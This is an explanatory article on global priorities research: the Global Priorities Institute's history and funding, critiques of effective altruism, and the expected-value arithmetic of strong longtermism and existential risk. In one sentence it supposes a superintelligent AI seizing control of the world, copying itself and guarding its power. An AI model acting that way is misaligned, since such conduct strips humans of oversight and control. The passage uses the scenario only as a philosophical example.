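# Global priorities research

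## What global priorities research is and who built it

Global priorities research is the academic study of how to use limited resources to do the most good. It draws mainly on philosophy and economics, with some psychology. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford, which opened in 2018 and closed in July 2025, was its centre for most of the field's short life. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill set out the definition in 2017 in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, which uses the name for the theoretical issues that arise in deciding how to use a given unit of resources "if our aim is to do the most good". The resources can be a donor's money, a graduate's working life or a government's budget. The good in question is impartial, so a stranger's interests count as much as a neighbour's.

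The question came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then acts on the answer. MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, started it around 2010, and it first focused on poverty and factory farming. By 2017, according to Greaves and MacAskill, its usual priorities were global health and development, farm animal welfare, and reducing existential risk, particularly from AI. The two wanted to know whether these were the right priorities.

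### The basic concepts

Effective altruists use the term cause prioritisation for comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming and pandemics, to decide which should get the next unit of resources. This is harder than comparing two projects of the same kind. Two ways of preventing blindness can be compared by cases averted per dollar. To compare a programme that prevents blindness with one that raises children's test scores, someone first has to construct a common measure of good.

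The movement's usual shortcut scores each problem on its scale (how many individuals it affects, and how badly), its tractability (how much progress a given amount of resources buys) and its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). With suitable definitions the three multiply into the quantity that matters:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

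The last factor measures neglectedness. An extra million dollars enlarges a $10 million field by 10% and a $1 billion field by 0.1%. The equation is true by arithmetic, but the rule of thumb that neglected problems are better buys also requires returns to diminish as spending grows. In politics, returns often increase instead, since a campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it has a majority. In a report on its work in 2020 and 2021, the Global Priorities Institute said its researchers were asking how far thresholds and increasing returns undermine neglectedness as a guide.

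The shortcut is based on expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, which is higher than that of saving nine for certain. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2017 that they simply assumed all prioritisation should be based on expected value, and treated scale, tractability and neglectedness as a practical way of finding it.

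An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and an existential risk is the risk of one. Many effective altruists prioritize these risks because of longtermism, a term with a stronger and a weaker sense. In 2017 Greaves and MacAskill used it for the claim that the value of present actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-term future. Philosophers now call claims this strong strong longtermism. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use the term for the weaker view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A government could accept the weaker view and still spend most of its money on the present.

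### From three causes to the far future

GPI published four rounds of research agendas, and the order of their contents is a fair guide to how the field's interests moved.

| Agenda | What stands first | Place of animal welfare | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Cause prioritisation, in five topics, the first of them longtermism | One of the five topics | An example of an existential risk |
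| February 2019 | The "longtermism paradigm", the institute's main focus | Appendix | No section |
| October 2020 | The same | Appendix | No section |
| November 2024 (philosophy) | The long-term future | A short entry among "other cause areas", and part of a section on minds | A section of its own |

The first version was broad. Besides cause prioritisation, it covered problems that arise whatever the cause, such as whether to give now or invest and give later, and why anyone who wants to do the most good would split donations between charities. Its last part was on the scope of effective altruism: whether anyone has an obligation to take it up, and whether it could serve as a political philosophy.

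The large change came fourteen months later, when Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) put longtermism first in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, gave it eight subsections and announced that it would be the main focus of GPI's own research for at least two years. They based longtermism on the premises that all the consequences of an act matter, including the indirect ones, and that a given harm or benefit matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs. Since sentient life might last a very long time, effects on the far future could then determine which available action is best. They chose this topic because the ideas seemed plausible, would change a good deal if correct, and had received little academic attention. This applies the reasoning about scale and neglectedness to the choice of research questions. It is a sensible way to judge which research might be useful,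 but it doesn't provide evidence that longtermism is true.

Animal welfare moved to an appendix of areas that GPI was not working on, for reasons of "capacity and focus". The questions about obligation moved there too, under the new title "the scope of welfare maximisation".

*A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) kept this structure and added more economics. It included new subsections on economic and population growth, inequality, and forecasting the long-term future, and expanded the one on institutions. It also put the second premise in economists' terms, as a zero rate of pure time preference. Pure time preference means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. The choice of rate matters a great deal over long periods. At 1% a year, one life now would outweigh about 20,000 lives a thousand years from now.

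In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) replaced the joint document with separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. Its *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) still puts the long-term future first, but longtermism as a thesis now takes up only one subsection of that part. A footnote explains that "the longtermism paradigm" had been a confusing title, since longtermism is also the name of a specific view. Two of the other three parts are largely new. One, on mind and value, covers which beings have moral status and which mental properties give them that status. The philosophers thought this could be crucial to prioritisation because the candidates include vast numbers of animals and, perhaps one day, of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have interests. The other covers the opportunities and catastrophic risks of advanced AI. The agenda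 widened partly because GPI had hired people in AI and psychology.

### People, money and closure

Five philosophers did much of the field's central work. Greaves was GPI's founding director and co-wrote its first three agendas. MacAskill helped found the movement and the institute, and presented longtermism to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ord, at Oxford's neighbouring Future of Humanity Institute, did the same for existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). Christian Tarsney studied how much the difficulty of predicting the far future weakens the case for trying to shape it, and how to treat very small probabilities. David Thorstad, whom GPI hired in autumn 2020, became the field's most persistent internal critic of longtermist arguments.

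GPI was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty and worked closely with the economics department. According to the university's launch notice, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, its seed money came from three sources. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave over £2 million. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured the posts of Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. The investor Shamil Chandaria committed £1 million.

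Open Philanthropy's share then grew. Its *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018) records a first grant of £2,410,953 (about $3.1 million) over five years, including a supplement in 2019. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) and the foundation's later grant pages list five more rounds: $3.3 million in April 2020, $3.3 million in June 2021, $2.3 million in August 2022, $2.5 million in February 2023 and $3.1 million in October 2023. The six rounds total about $17.6 million, but this doesn't show GPI's yearly budget, because GPI had other funders and some of the grants covered several years ahead. Open Philanthropy also changed how it categorized the grants. It placed the first under support for effective altruism, the one that Good Ventures lists for 2021 under growing a community of researchers on humanity's long-run future, and those from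 2022 onward under global catastrophic risks.

Two smaller groups also worked in the field. MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. According to the *Forethought Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, the foundation worked closely with GPI until it shut down in 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave it a grant of about $349,000. Open Philanthropy's own worldview investigations team wrote long reports on questions, mostly about AI, whose answers would change where Open Philanthropy gave money.

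The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was productive for its size. By early 2022 it had 15 full-time researchers. In the 2020–21 academic year it ran three online workshops for 118 philosophers and 61 economists from elsewhere. In its closing notice, GPI listed 20 academic workshops in all, two series of memorial lectures, and a training programme that sent young economists on to Stanford, MIT and other leading departments. The publication list attached to the notice includes papers by GPI's own philosophers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, while the papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review* are by affiliates employed at other universities. GPI built its own research group in philosophy, but in economics it worked more by connecting researchers based elsewhere.

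*Essays on Longtermism*, the largest single product, appeared after the institute had closed. The 608-page open-access volume from Oxford University Press has an introduction and 30 chapters. Its four parts cover whether to accept longtermism, how far anyone can predict or control the far future, which priorities would follow, and what would change in political and legal institutions. Critics wrote a good share of the book. Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best, and Emma Curran asks what complaints future people could really have against us.

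Eva Vivalt, an economist from the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves as director in 2023 and set out her aims in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. She resigned for personal reasons in late 2024. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, and the closing notice gives no reason.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its worldview team wound down in the second half of that year. Ozzie, a member of the EA Forum, remarked that a different group, the cause prioritisation team for global catastrophic risks, had disappeared. That team's last leader replied that the worldview team had ended because its members left for other jobs, while management had closed the prioritisation team because it "never really achieved product-market fit". According to the leader, programme staff knew their areas better than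 a central team did, and the central team had ended up doing little that most people would call cause prioritisation. This is one person's account, but it is awkward for the field, because a rich grantmaker strongly influenced by the field's ideas had tried to keep such a team for catastrophic risks and had not found enough use for it. The leader added that the model worked better in global health, where digging into new literatures and building quantitative models is more fruitful.

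The work is now spread across several institutions. Thorstad and his co-editor Jacob Barrett are at Vanderbilt University, and other former staff and affiliates hold posts elsewhere. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation with its own, unrelated Worldview Investigations Team, has published an agenda on how to spend limited altruistic resources. MacAskill co-founded Forethought, which succeeded his foundation and studies the transition to advanced AI.

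### The charge of in-house philosophy

Critics had reason to ask whether global priorities research was an academic field or the in-house philosophy of the effective altruism movement. In 2017 Greaves and MacAskill included in GPI's mission "to gain widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA throughout academia", an unusual aim for an academic institute. They also complained that most academic writing on effective altruism was "external critique", when they wanted internal engagement with the questions that become urgent once one takes the project seriously. The 2019 mission statement dropped the movement's name and described GPI's mission only as foundational research on how to do good. But GPI still shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, recruited partly from the movement, and got a large part of its money from one grantmaker committed to effective altruism. In its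 plans for 2022, GPI expressed concern about becoming too "ivory-tower" and proposed closer contact with the movement's practitioners "for the purpose of steering GPI research". GPI described its staff as heavily white and male.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career researchers on existential risk, made the most developed criticism of method. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated their field. This approach defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a vast amount of possible future value, which could include a contented society that never developed much further as well as extinction. In the version published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) stress that most people do not hold the values behind such a definition, though the risks concern everybody. They also wanted researchers to depend less on a few large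 funders. They were writing about existential risk studies rather than GPI, but their criticism also applies to GPI because the 2017 agenda likewise defines existential risk in terms of lost potential. They said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, in disputes about whether to publish it and whether funders in the movement would stop supporting them and their institutions. This does not show that any funder retaliated, but it does show that researchers thought it possible, which is enough to make some of them hold back.

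The crudest version of the charge, that GPI was a propaganda office, does not fit its record. In its 2017 agenda, GPI invited researchers to attack the movement's beliefs as well as defend them. It then hired Thorstad, published his paper on the limited scope of longtermism in its working paper series in 2021, and kept him on as he argued against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. GPI also publicised his critical papers to effective altruists in several posts listed in the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry. Greaves later edited *Essays on Longtermism* with him. Given this record, the philosophers' 2024 statement that they advocated no collective view is believable.

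Thorstad mostly disputes the calculations and the scope of the conclusions, while Alice Crary, a moral philosopher at the New School in New York, objects to the framework. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she argued that ranking options by measurable benefit per dollar favours discrete projects with countable results and neglects collective struggles to change the institutions that produce the suffering. Her related philosophical objection is that effective altruists try to judge from a detached and impartial standpoint, from which she thinks nobody can properly recognise an injustice. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she extended the criticism to concern for the far future, which she thinks draws attention away from present misery and leaves harmful economic structures unexamined. She also described how a modest Oxford enterprise had grown into a network of groups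 directing over $400 million a year.

Hiring internal dissenters does not answer Crary's objection, since a person can disagree with every longtermist calculation and still accept the standpoint she rejects. GPI came closer to her concerns when it recruited Barrett, a political philosopher, and set up working groups on institutions and on social justice and longtermism. The question about thresholds in political change is close to her institutional objection, in an economist's terms. But the effort stayed small. GPI's final publication list has six papers under political philosophy, compared with forty on future generations, existential risk and population ethics.

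## The calculation behind strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that the far future matters most in our most important decisions. Its main defence is a calculation. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated how much good $100 does when spent on malaria nets and when spent on preventing a catastrophe that would ruin the future. On their main assumptions, spending it on preventing the catastrophe does up to forty trillion times as much good as spending it on nets.

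### The thesis and the benchmark

The axiological version of the thesis, which concerns what is best, has two clauses. In the most important decisions people face today:

1. Any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future.
2. Any option that is near-best overall also brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

The far future means everything after a surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now. A benefit is an improvement on wasting the money, and its size depends on what the decision-maker could expect at the time, not on the actual outcome. Greaves and MacAskill applied both clauses of the thesis to a society or a philanthropist free to spend money on any cause, and to a graduate choosing a career. The thesis would still hold even if the clauses were false of every other decision.

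Greaves and MacAskill used insecticide-treated bednets to estimate how much good money can do in the short run. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and they treated this as roughly the most that short-run spending can achieve. They left out farm animals and admitted that some speculative project might do better than nets. They also initially assumed that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

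### Future lives and persistent states

If humanity stays on Earth at ten billion lives per century and lasts a million years, as a mammal species might, 10¹⁴ lives are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill also used the researcher Toby Newberry's larger estimates of 10²⁷ lives for a civilisation spread across the solar system and 10³⁶ for one spread across the Milky Way. With conscious digital beings, the total could reach 10⁴⁵.

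These scenarios differ so much in size that the largest one nearly always dominates the expected number of lives. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way alone contributes 10³². Greaves and MacAskill thought any reasonable estimate had to be at least 10²⁴. They worried about relying on far-fetched scenarios, so they also used 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, and 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and digital minds. Thornley's *Summary* also reaches 10¹⁴, but by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at ten billion lives per century.

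A vast future matters to a decision only if someone can predictably change it, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade too fast to do this. They respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world whose expected duration, once it begins, is extremely long. Suppose the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other, and that something people do now changes the odds. The effect of that action will last as long as the state does.

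Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity will not evolve again. Their other example is control of the world by a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals or a dictator's. Such an AI would not age, could copy itself, and could watch for every threat to its power.

In one example, Greaves and MacAskill put the coming century's risk of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1%. They assumed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1% of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 would lower the chance by one in a trillion. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, each $100 would save a trillion lives in expectation.

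| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety work beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000. Pandemic preparedness falls just short of bednets, and asteroid detection falls far short. The claim that the thesis holds even without space settlement or digital minds therefore depends on AI, the example with the weakest evidence. Experts tended to put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, well above the 0.1% used in the calculation. But no survey supports the assumption about what $1 billion would achieve, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness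 of AI safety work.

Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to be pessimistic enough to reverse the result. Their example of such pessimism is a 0.001% risk, of which $1 billion removes only 0.001%. However, someone who accepted their 0.1% risk but thought $1 billion would remove only 0.00025% of it would rate AI safety spending as no more cost-effective than bednets, on the lowest estimate of the future population. That is very pessimistic, but nobody has measured the effect, and some safety spending may backfire.

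Proponents of strong longtermism also argue that if no present project is good enough, society could pay for research to find one, or invest the money until one turns up. This makes it hard to reject the thesis merely because today's projects look weak, provided that later decision-makers use the research and the money well.

### What happens if the risk stays high

Many longtermists think humanity is in great danger. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He estimated the combined risk from natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000 and the risk from climate change at one in 1,000, and he attributed a large share of the rest to engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward* that estimates this high usually weaken the case for reducing the risk, even though they seem to strengthen it.

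He started from a model of Ord's. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones together is v/r. At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries' worth. Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

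(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage does not depend on how high the risk is. A 10% cut is worth 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century, whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only v. As Harris explains in *Summary*, the future is probably short if risk is high, and there is little danger to remove if risk is low.

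The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Keep the 20% risk for this century, but let it fall to 0.1% in every later one. Cutting 20% to 18% still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but survival now leads to 1,000 centuries' worth of expected value instead of five. The cut is worth 20v, which is 200 times as much. The assumption behind this figure is the time of perils hypothesis: today's danger is great but brief, and if humanity survives it, lasting safety will follow. The value of the same 10% cut, by Thorstad's formula, depends heavily on how soon and how low:

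| Risk per century after the perils | 1 perilous century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the perils last long, humanity probably won't survive them, whatever anyone does now. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, and the second should try to enjoy the time left.

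Other changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk much less. At a constant 20% risk, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v if the value of successive centuries grows linearly, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only about 0.56v.

The model also lowers the estimate for AI. With ten billion lives per century and a constant total risk of 20%, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI give 0.05 lives per $100. That is still twice the figure for bednets, but far below a trillion. With a constant total risk of 1%, the estimate is one life per $100.

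So it matters a great deal whether safety is coming soon. If new technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Thorstad examined three reasons for expecting the opposite:

- **Wisdom.** Humanity may learn to handle its own power, as Ord hopes. Thorstad found no detailed account of how this would cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. Even complete unity among nations, he reckoned, would make the problem at most twenty times more important to whoever was in charge, since many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people.
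- **Wealth.** In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and spend more on safety, so risk first rises and then falls. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments. But consumption drives risk in the model, whereas the risks that worry longtermists most come from technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally.
- **Space.** Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids. They would do much less, at least for many centuries, against an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

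He set aside a fourth argument, that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is a serious gap, because the case for strong longtermism depends more on AI than on any other example.

### Errors in the published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, found related faults in well-known estimates. The first is to treat risk over the whole future as if people today could control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, if 10¹⁶ lives are to come over the next billion years. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must stay below about two in a million in every century. That is about 100,000 times lower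 than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century.

The second error is to ignore background risk, since people who escape one catastrophe can still die in another. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose work Greaves and MacAskill used for pandemics, estimated in one of their models that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century and assumed that the programme would lower the risk only in the present century, which raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost was $1,800 to $5,000, still well above the roughly $100 that he gives for the best global health charities.

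The third is to confuse the number of lives a place could support with the number it is likely to have. Fertility is falling almost everywhere. If it settles at 1.66 births per woman, the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion lives at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's AI spending would save 0.03 lives per $100, about the same as spending on bednets. Thorstad notes that digital populations might grow in ways that human ones do not, so the very large estimates of future lives may depend on digital minds.

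Population models also give a reason to doubt that preventing extinction deserves special priority. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Summary thread*, point out that a catastrophe killing 10% of people might also remove 10% of all future lives, if the population never recovers. Preventing it would then save as many future lives per present life saved as preventing extinction would. Extinction is worse by this measure only if populations partly recover from smaller disasters, and in several standard models that recovery is not guaranteed.

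Defenders of longtermism reply that they don't need to win these arguments outright. Since their case rests on expected value, even a modest credence in a long, safe future may be enough, depending on how large that future is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20%. The 10% cut is then worth 0.3v, which is still modest. But a 1% chance of a safe future with 10²⁴ lives makes the same cut worth about 20 billion v.

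*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point about averages. Someone who finds constant risks of 20% and 0.1% equally credible should value survival at about 500v, the average of 5v and 1,000v. A constant risk of 0.2% would give the same value. The critique adds that many existential catastrophes would leave survivors, so not every such catastrophe would cut the future short.

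The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the 1% is hard to justify. It is the probability that risk will fall by orders of magnitude and stay low for an immensely long time, and that estimate needs evidence too. If the probability were one in a trillion, the future of 10²⁴ lives would add only 2v, and with probabilities that small the dispute is about fanaticism. Strong longtermism can therefore be maintained under Thorstad's models, but only by those who can defend a non-negligible probability of a very long and safe future.

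### Moral objections

Some people deny that adding happy people to the world is good in itself. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Extinction kills the people alive at the time, but it does not harm those who would have been born later, because they never exist. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this may defeat their asteroid and pandemic examples, and again rely on AI instead. A world controlled by a superintelligence might contain a vast population either way, and work on AI could make those lives better. The same reply works for pessimists who expect the future to be bad on balance. It requires that the inhabitants of such a world, who might mostly be AIs, can be well or badly off. It also fails on the narrowest person-affecting views, which do not allow comparisons between populations of different people, but Greaves and MacAskill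 reject those views as implausible.

A second group of critics refuses to add up small benefits across many people. Even $1 billion spent on AI safety gives each future person only a one-in-100,000 chance of benefiting, and these critics don't think any number of such chances can outweigh a child's life. Greaves and MacAskill answer with cases where small chances do seem to create duties, such as voting, or a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. They concede in a footnote that these cases are importantly different, because nobody in them gives up an opportunity to save many identified people. The reply therefore shows that tiny individual benefits can count for something, but not that they outweigh large benefits to people who need help now.

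The third objection is that people are allowed to care more about their contemporaries, just as they are allowed to care more about their families. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument, but they reject any such rate, as nearly all moral philosophers do. Economists are more divided. In one survey of experts on discounting, 38% agreed with a zero rate. Partiality is a more promising objection because it doesn't require preferring earlier dates as such. Greaves and MacAskill cite work by Mogensen and reply that plausible forms of partiality probably don't discount the future enough to defeat their argument.

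How heavily a donor must discount future lives to prefer bednets depends on how many future lives the alternative offers per $100. If it offers a trillion, the donor would have to count a contemporary's life as worth forty trillion future ones. The ratio falls to 4,000 on the lowest population estimate, and to two with a constant 20% risk per century. Thorstad makes the same general point, that many moral objections become stronger when the numbers are smaller.

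### From "best" to "ought"

The best option is not always required, or even permitted. Most people think they may spend some money on themselves even when donating it would do more good, and that they may not kill one person to save two. To support the deontic version of their thesis, Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and the option violates no serious moral constraint. They think decisions about charitable giving and careers meet these conditions. The principle is compatible with absolute prohibitions, and they deny that it would justify atrocities for the sake of the long term.

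Mogensen has challenged this step by appealing to the non-identity problem. Major policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after some generations different policies produce different people. Someone born under the worse policy would never have existed under the better one. If that person's life is worth living, it is hard to say whom the worse policy wronged. One future can therefore be much better than another without anyone having a claim on us to bring it about.

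Greaves and MacAskill respond with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are, yet governments clearly ought to act. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the welfare of such people creates no obligations. It is less effective against the milder claim that these obligations are weaker than those to people who already exist, which is all a defender of bednets needs. The argument also needs very high stakes. If AI spending is only twice as good as bednets, the first condition is no longer met.

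### How far the thesis reaches

Even a sound argument about philanthropy might have little relevance to other decisions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two positions. Minimal longtermism holds that a few risks to the far future are well worth reducing at present, and that this settles a small set of choices. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many ways to improve the far future, that they determine the value of nearly all choices, and that this would remain true even after society had invested heavily in them. The standard arguments support only the minimal position. Greaves and Tarsney do not firmly conclude which is more plausible.

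In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that strong longtermism applies to only a narrow range of decisions. He says large, lasting effects are rare, and cites economic history. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in standard economic indicators between the most and least damaged areas. He also argues that when an action might have lasting effects, the possible good and bad effects often largely cancel out in expectation, because there is so little evidence about which are more likely. Finally, people can choose only among options they are aware of. For example, saving the sight of some particular group of children might change the course of history, but no donor knows which children they are.

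Thorstad grants that the American asteroid survey of the 1990s may escape all three problems, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress had a workable programme available. He doubts that much work on AI and engineered pandemics escapes them, since there is less evidence and the industries are hard to influence. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry safer, but he suggests that the money may have helped to fund the development of dangerous systems.

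## Unpredictable effects and tiny probabilities

The case for strong longtermism rests on multiplying a small change in the odds of catastrophe by a vast number of future lives. Even someone who accepts both figures may doubt that the product should guide action. Later events may cancel the benefit, people may be unable to tell whether an action will help or harm, and the chances may be too small to act on.

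### Effects that fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asked whether the importance of the future grows faster with distance than our ability to influence it shrinks. Forecasting research gives some reason for pessimism. In Philip Tetlock's studies, the accuracy of political experts fell close to chance within about five years, though it remained better than chance. Nobody has comparable data on forecasts over centuries. Tarsney thinks the obstacle is ignorance more than lack of power. In his example, someone who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's key people and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to get them to follow it.

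Tarsney compared two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he takes as his unit of value. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now, which is when he defines the far future as beginning. That gain lasts only until a later event makes it irrelevant. For example, a new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation, or, if humanity had died out, another species might have evolved to replace it or aliens might have settled the region. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

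If humanity stays on Earth in a steady state, then:

value of the research = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, v is the value of one year of civilisation on Earth, and T is the date after which no civilisation can survive. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, and the research is worth about pv/r. If humanity settles other stars, the value of each year grows as the settled region does:

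value of the research = p × ∫₀ᵀ (v + w × n(st)) e^(−rt) dt

Settlers travel outwards at speed s, n(st) is the number of stars within the distance they have covered, and w is the yearly value per star. Tarsney calls this the cubic growth model, because the number of stars rises roughly with the cube of the distance. He chose most of his inputs to make things hard for longtermism:

| Input | Value | Reasoning |
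|---|---|---|
| p | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | All human labour for 1,000 years would raise the chance of survival by 1%, and $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour |
| v | 6 billion healthy years | About what humanity produces each year now |
| w | 300 million healthy years | People live on Earth-like planets at familiar densities |
| s | A tenth of the speed of light | Faster travel looks physically possible |
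| T | 500 million years on Earth, 10¹⁴ years in space | The Sun makes Earth too hot, or the last stars burn out |

He did not set a value for r because it matters most and is the hardest to estimate. The results below show the value of the pandemic research as a multiple of the health programmes' value.

| r per year | Average gap between events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
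|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.000135 | 7,400 years | 0.00009 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

With space settlement, the research has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 a year. Around that threshold its value varies with 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes it 10,000 times as valuable. Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is at the high end of plausible long-run rates. The constant 20% risk per century in Thorstad's examples comes to about 0.0022 a year, some sixteen times the threshold, while 1% per century is just below it. But Tarsney's r applies only after the first thousand years, so his model allows for a time of perils before then.

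On Earth, the research is the better choice only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years. The chance that another intelligent species evolves here may alone exceed that. But this result depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the future civilisation produces a hundred times as much value as today's, the threshold rises to 0.006.

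Tarsney then allowed for uncertainty about which model and which rate are right. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is a millionth or lower. That possibility alone makes the research worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. Thornley explains that adding a one-in-a-million chance that an average star supports 10²⁵ lives makes the research worth over a hundred billion times as much as the programmes. Supporting that many lives would require simulated minds running on computers built around the stars.

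Tarsney concluded that anyone willing to maximise expected value, however small the probabilities involved, should fund the research. But its advantage may come entirely from scenarios with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, although a more optimistic reader could put the figure nearer 10⁻⁸. One reviewer of the paper was inclined to give the most extravagant assumptions a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution to expected value negligible. Tarsney thought this overconfident but admitted that the evidence does not clearly refute it.

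### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumes that p is positive, meaning that the research makes survival more likely. A donor who cannot tell whether the research helps or harms has no value of p to put into the formula. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences will be better or worse than an alternative's.

James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, are in this position almost all the time. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the good deed. According to a famous story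 told by a German priest, Max Tremmel, a boy named Johann Kühberger once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

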